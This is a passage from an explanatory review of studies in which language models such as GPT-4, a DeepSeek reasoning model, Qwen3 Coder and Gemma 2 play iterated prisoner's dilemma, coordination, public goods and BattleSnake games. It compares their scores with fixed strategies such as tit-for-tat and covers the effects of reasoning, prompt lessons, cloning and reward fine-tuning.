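Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round, even with an opponent that always defected, and scored about 16 points less than either tit-for-tat or random play. GPT-4 scored more than tit-for-tat because it behaved like grim trigger. It kept defecting against the opponent that defected once, even though that opponent cooperated in the other nine rounds. None of the three opponents retaliated, so defecting every time was the best strategy. GPT-4 would have lost points by playing this way against an opponent that responds to how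 it is treated.

Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options, their labels and the units of the payoffs, but GPT-4 still hardly ever returned to cooperation. It did start cooperating again when the prompt said that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

GPT-4 did worse in a coordination game called Battle of the Sexes. The players score only if they choose the same option, and each prefers a different one, so one gets 10 points and the other 7. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played a program that alternated between the options, it chose its own favourite in all ten rounds and scored 50 points. Simply switching every round would have scored 85. (Tit-for-tat would be a terrible rule here, because copying the alternating program's last move misses it in every round after the first.)

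Like cloned policies, GPT-4 could predict moves without playing well. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, it got the pattern right from round 5 onwards. When they then told it to make a prediction before choosing its own move, it began to alternate, which raised its score to 71.

### When reasoning makes the move worse

Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, examined how this affects play. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, play 250 matches of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five fixed opponents. The prompt showed the model the last ten rounds and gave a 70 per cent chance of another round, but didn't name the game or the opponent's strategy.

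Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut the model's reasoning off at different points and asked for a decision, which let them see how its choice changed as it reasoned.

| Opponent | Probability of the best move before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.271 | 0.833 |
| Always defect | 0.342 | 0.936 |
| Random play | 0.320 | 0.868 |
| Grim trigger | 0.407 | 0.879 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.713 | 0.352 |

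Reasoning helped the model against four opponents and hurt it against tit-for-tat. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds that the model ended with the wrong idea of tit-for-tat, it had the right one earlier in the same chain of reasoning and abandoned it.

The model's own defections made the mistake harder to correct. Tit-for-tat answered each defection with another, and as its defections built up in the record, the model increasingly misidentified it as a strategy that always defects and defected more itself. The model's average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the history in the prompt would look the same for tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect, so the model would have to cooperate to find out which it was facing.

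Grim trigger's high figure in the table is misleading. After the model's first defection, its best move against grim trigger is always to defect. The model gets credit for choosing that move in nearly every later round, although its first defection had already ended its chance of earning 3 points a round.

The published probabilities are enough for a rough estimate of the model's scores in points per round.

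| Opponent | DeepSeek model (estimate) | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Always defect | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Random play | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.7 to 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Grim trigger | 1.2 to 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Mean | 2.3 to 2.4 | 2.4 |

Over all five opponents, the model scored the same as tit-for-tat or slightly lower. Against tit-for-tat, it earned less than the average of about 2.25 that random play would earn. About three quarters of the points it gained over tit-for-tat came from exploiting the unconditional cooperator, and the rest came from defecting against random play.

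### Why the studies seem to disagree

The choice of opponents could explain much of the difference between these results. In a field of only unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players, the DeepSeek model would finish ahead of tit-for-tat if cooperators made up more than roughly 40 per cent of the field, and behind it otherwise. GPT-4 did well against opponents that never retaliate, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in a tournament where most matches ended before any player could retaliate.

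The studies also use different measures, none of which is a baseline gap. Singh and colleagues report wins and leads, which favour defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros count surviving copies. Akata and colleagues mainly report each model's score as a share of the most it could have earned if its opponent had helped. GPT-4 reached 87 per cent in games of the prisoner's dilemma type.

Differences in prompts may also matter, but they can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical prompts and the same opponents, but made opposite choices when matches were likely to end immediately. None of the studies repeated another's conditions with the same model, so it's impossible to tell how much each factor contributes.

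| Study | Models | Fixed strategies | Match length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Not named in the text | 240 | 50 rounds, or 20 on average |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 10 | About 1 to 10 on average |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Claude 3 Haiku | 2 | About 10 on average |
| Akata and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B, text-davinci-002 and -003 | 3 | 10 |
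| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5 | 30 |

None of the named models played a full catalogue in these experiments. All are small or more than a year old, so current models may play very differently.

### Lessons in the prompt

A model can also learn bad habits from its prompt, without further training. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested this with groups of four models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The final game was a ten-round public goods game, in which players contribute tokens to a shared pot that grows and is then split equally. After each round, a player could pay to punish another.

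Some groups first played a series of shorter games, starting with a three-round prisoner's dilemma. After each game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a strategic lesson from the results, and Madmoun and Lahlou added it to the prompts for the next game.

| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| One shorter public goods game, with a lesson | 199.0 |
| Full series in random order, with lessons | 182.0 |
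| Full series, with lessons | 153.6 |
| Full series, with neutral remarks in place of lessons | 251.1 |

The full series of lessons lowered payoffs by 27.4 per cent. The neutral remarks, such as advice to consider the options carefully, did not lower them, so the content of the lessons caused the drop. Cooperation is rarely worthwhile in a three-round game, and the models applied that conclusion to a longer game where it did not hold. One model's output gave lessons from the prisoner's dilemma as the reason for defecting in the first round.

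This resembles training against a narrow pool, but it is much easier to undo because the lessons can be deleted from the prompt. All four players had the same lessons, so the results don't show how one badly taught model would do against fixed strategies.

### Fine-tuning on recorded matches

In *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent*, Zhang (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on recorded matches, which is behaviour cloning with a language model. The game was BattleSnake, where programs steer snakes around a board. In each of 15 rounds, the model edits the program that steers its snake, then sees how the program performed in 1,000 simulated games.

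Zhang compared several sets of recordings. The results below leave out rounds with lopsided or all-tied results, most of which came from broken programs.

| Recordings used for fine-tuning | Opponent | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own matches | Original model | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | Original model | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewritten | Original model | 9 | 3 | 1 |
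| Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewritten | Qwen3 Coder Plus | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewritten | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The model improved modestly by learning from its own matches, but the gain is uncertain because a fair coin would produce a result of 8–2 or better about 5 per cent of the time. Learning from recordings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 Coder Plus often led to rounds in which every game was a tie or a program wouldn't run. If each comparison was a single 15-round tournament, only three rounds counted for the model that learned from Gemini. Leaving out the other rounds makes that model look more reliable than it was.

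Typical errors included deleting the code that starts the program, or replacing large parts of a file and breaking its structure. Zhang found that the model seldom checked its edits before submitting them. A clone learns from a stronger agent's edits, which suit the program that agent has built, so it has few examples of how to repair its own program once it has gone wrong. Cloned policies have the same difficulty in simpler games.

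Zhang got better results by rewriting the Claude recordings so that each step stated what the agent had observed, why it was acting and what it was about to do. The commands stayed the same. Fine-tuning on the original recordings had led to the same kinds of broken program, so the added explanations probably caused the improvement. The fine-tuned model looked at earlier results in about 22 per cent of its actions, compared with 1 per cent for the original model.

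Results also depended heavily on the number of steps in each training example. Models trained on four or six steps beat the original model, while those trained on two or eight lost to it 12 rounds to 1. Even the best clone lost every round to the agent it had copied. No fixed BattleSnake program took part, so these results don't measure the gap between the models and a fixed strategy.

### Fine-tuning by reward

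In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a very small language model, on its own scores in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When two copies trained against each other, both ended up defecting and averaged 1.00 point a round, like the independent learners in earlier experiments.

Garcia Segura and colleagues then replaced one copy with an opponent shaper. The ordinary learner updated its weights after every 20-round match. The shaper updated only after five matches, and its prompt included a running count of each outcome, so it could learn how its moves affected the learner's later behaviour. The shaper cooperated often at first, then less while the learner kept cooperating.

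By the end of training, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and the learner 0.10. These scores are impossible with the usual payoffs, but they fit a version of the game in which a lone defector earns 4 points instead of 5. In that version, tit-for-tat would still average at least 0.95 points a round over 20 rounds against the shaper, at least 0.85 more than the learner did. Learners that started with other levels of cooperation did no better, averaging between 0.01 and 0.07.

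The same method can also help the learner. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that it earned most from mutual cooperation, the learner also cooperated and averaged 2.86 points a round. The learner's model and training method were the same in all three experiments, but its final score ranged from 0.10 to 2.86 depending on its training partner.
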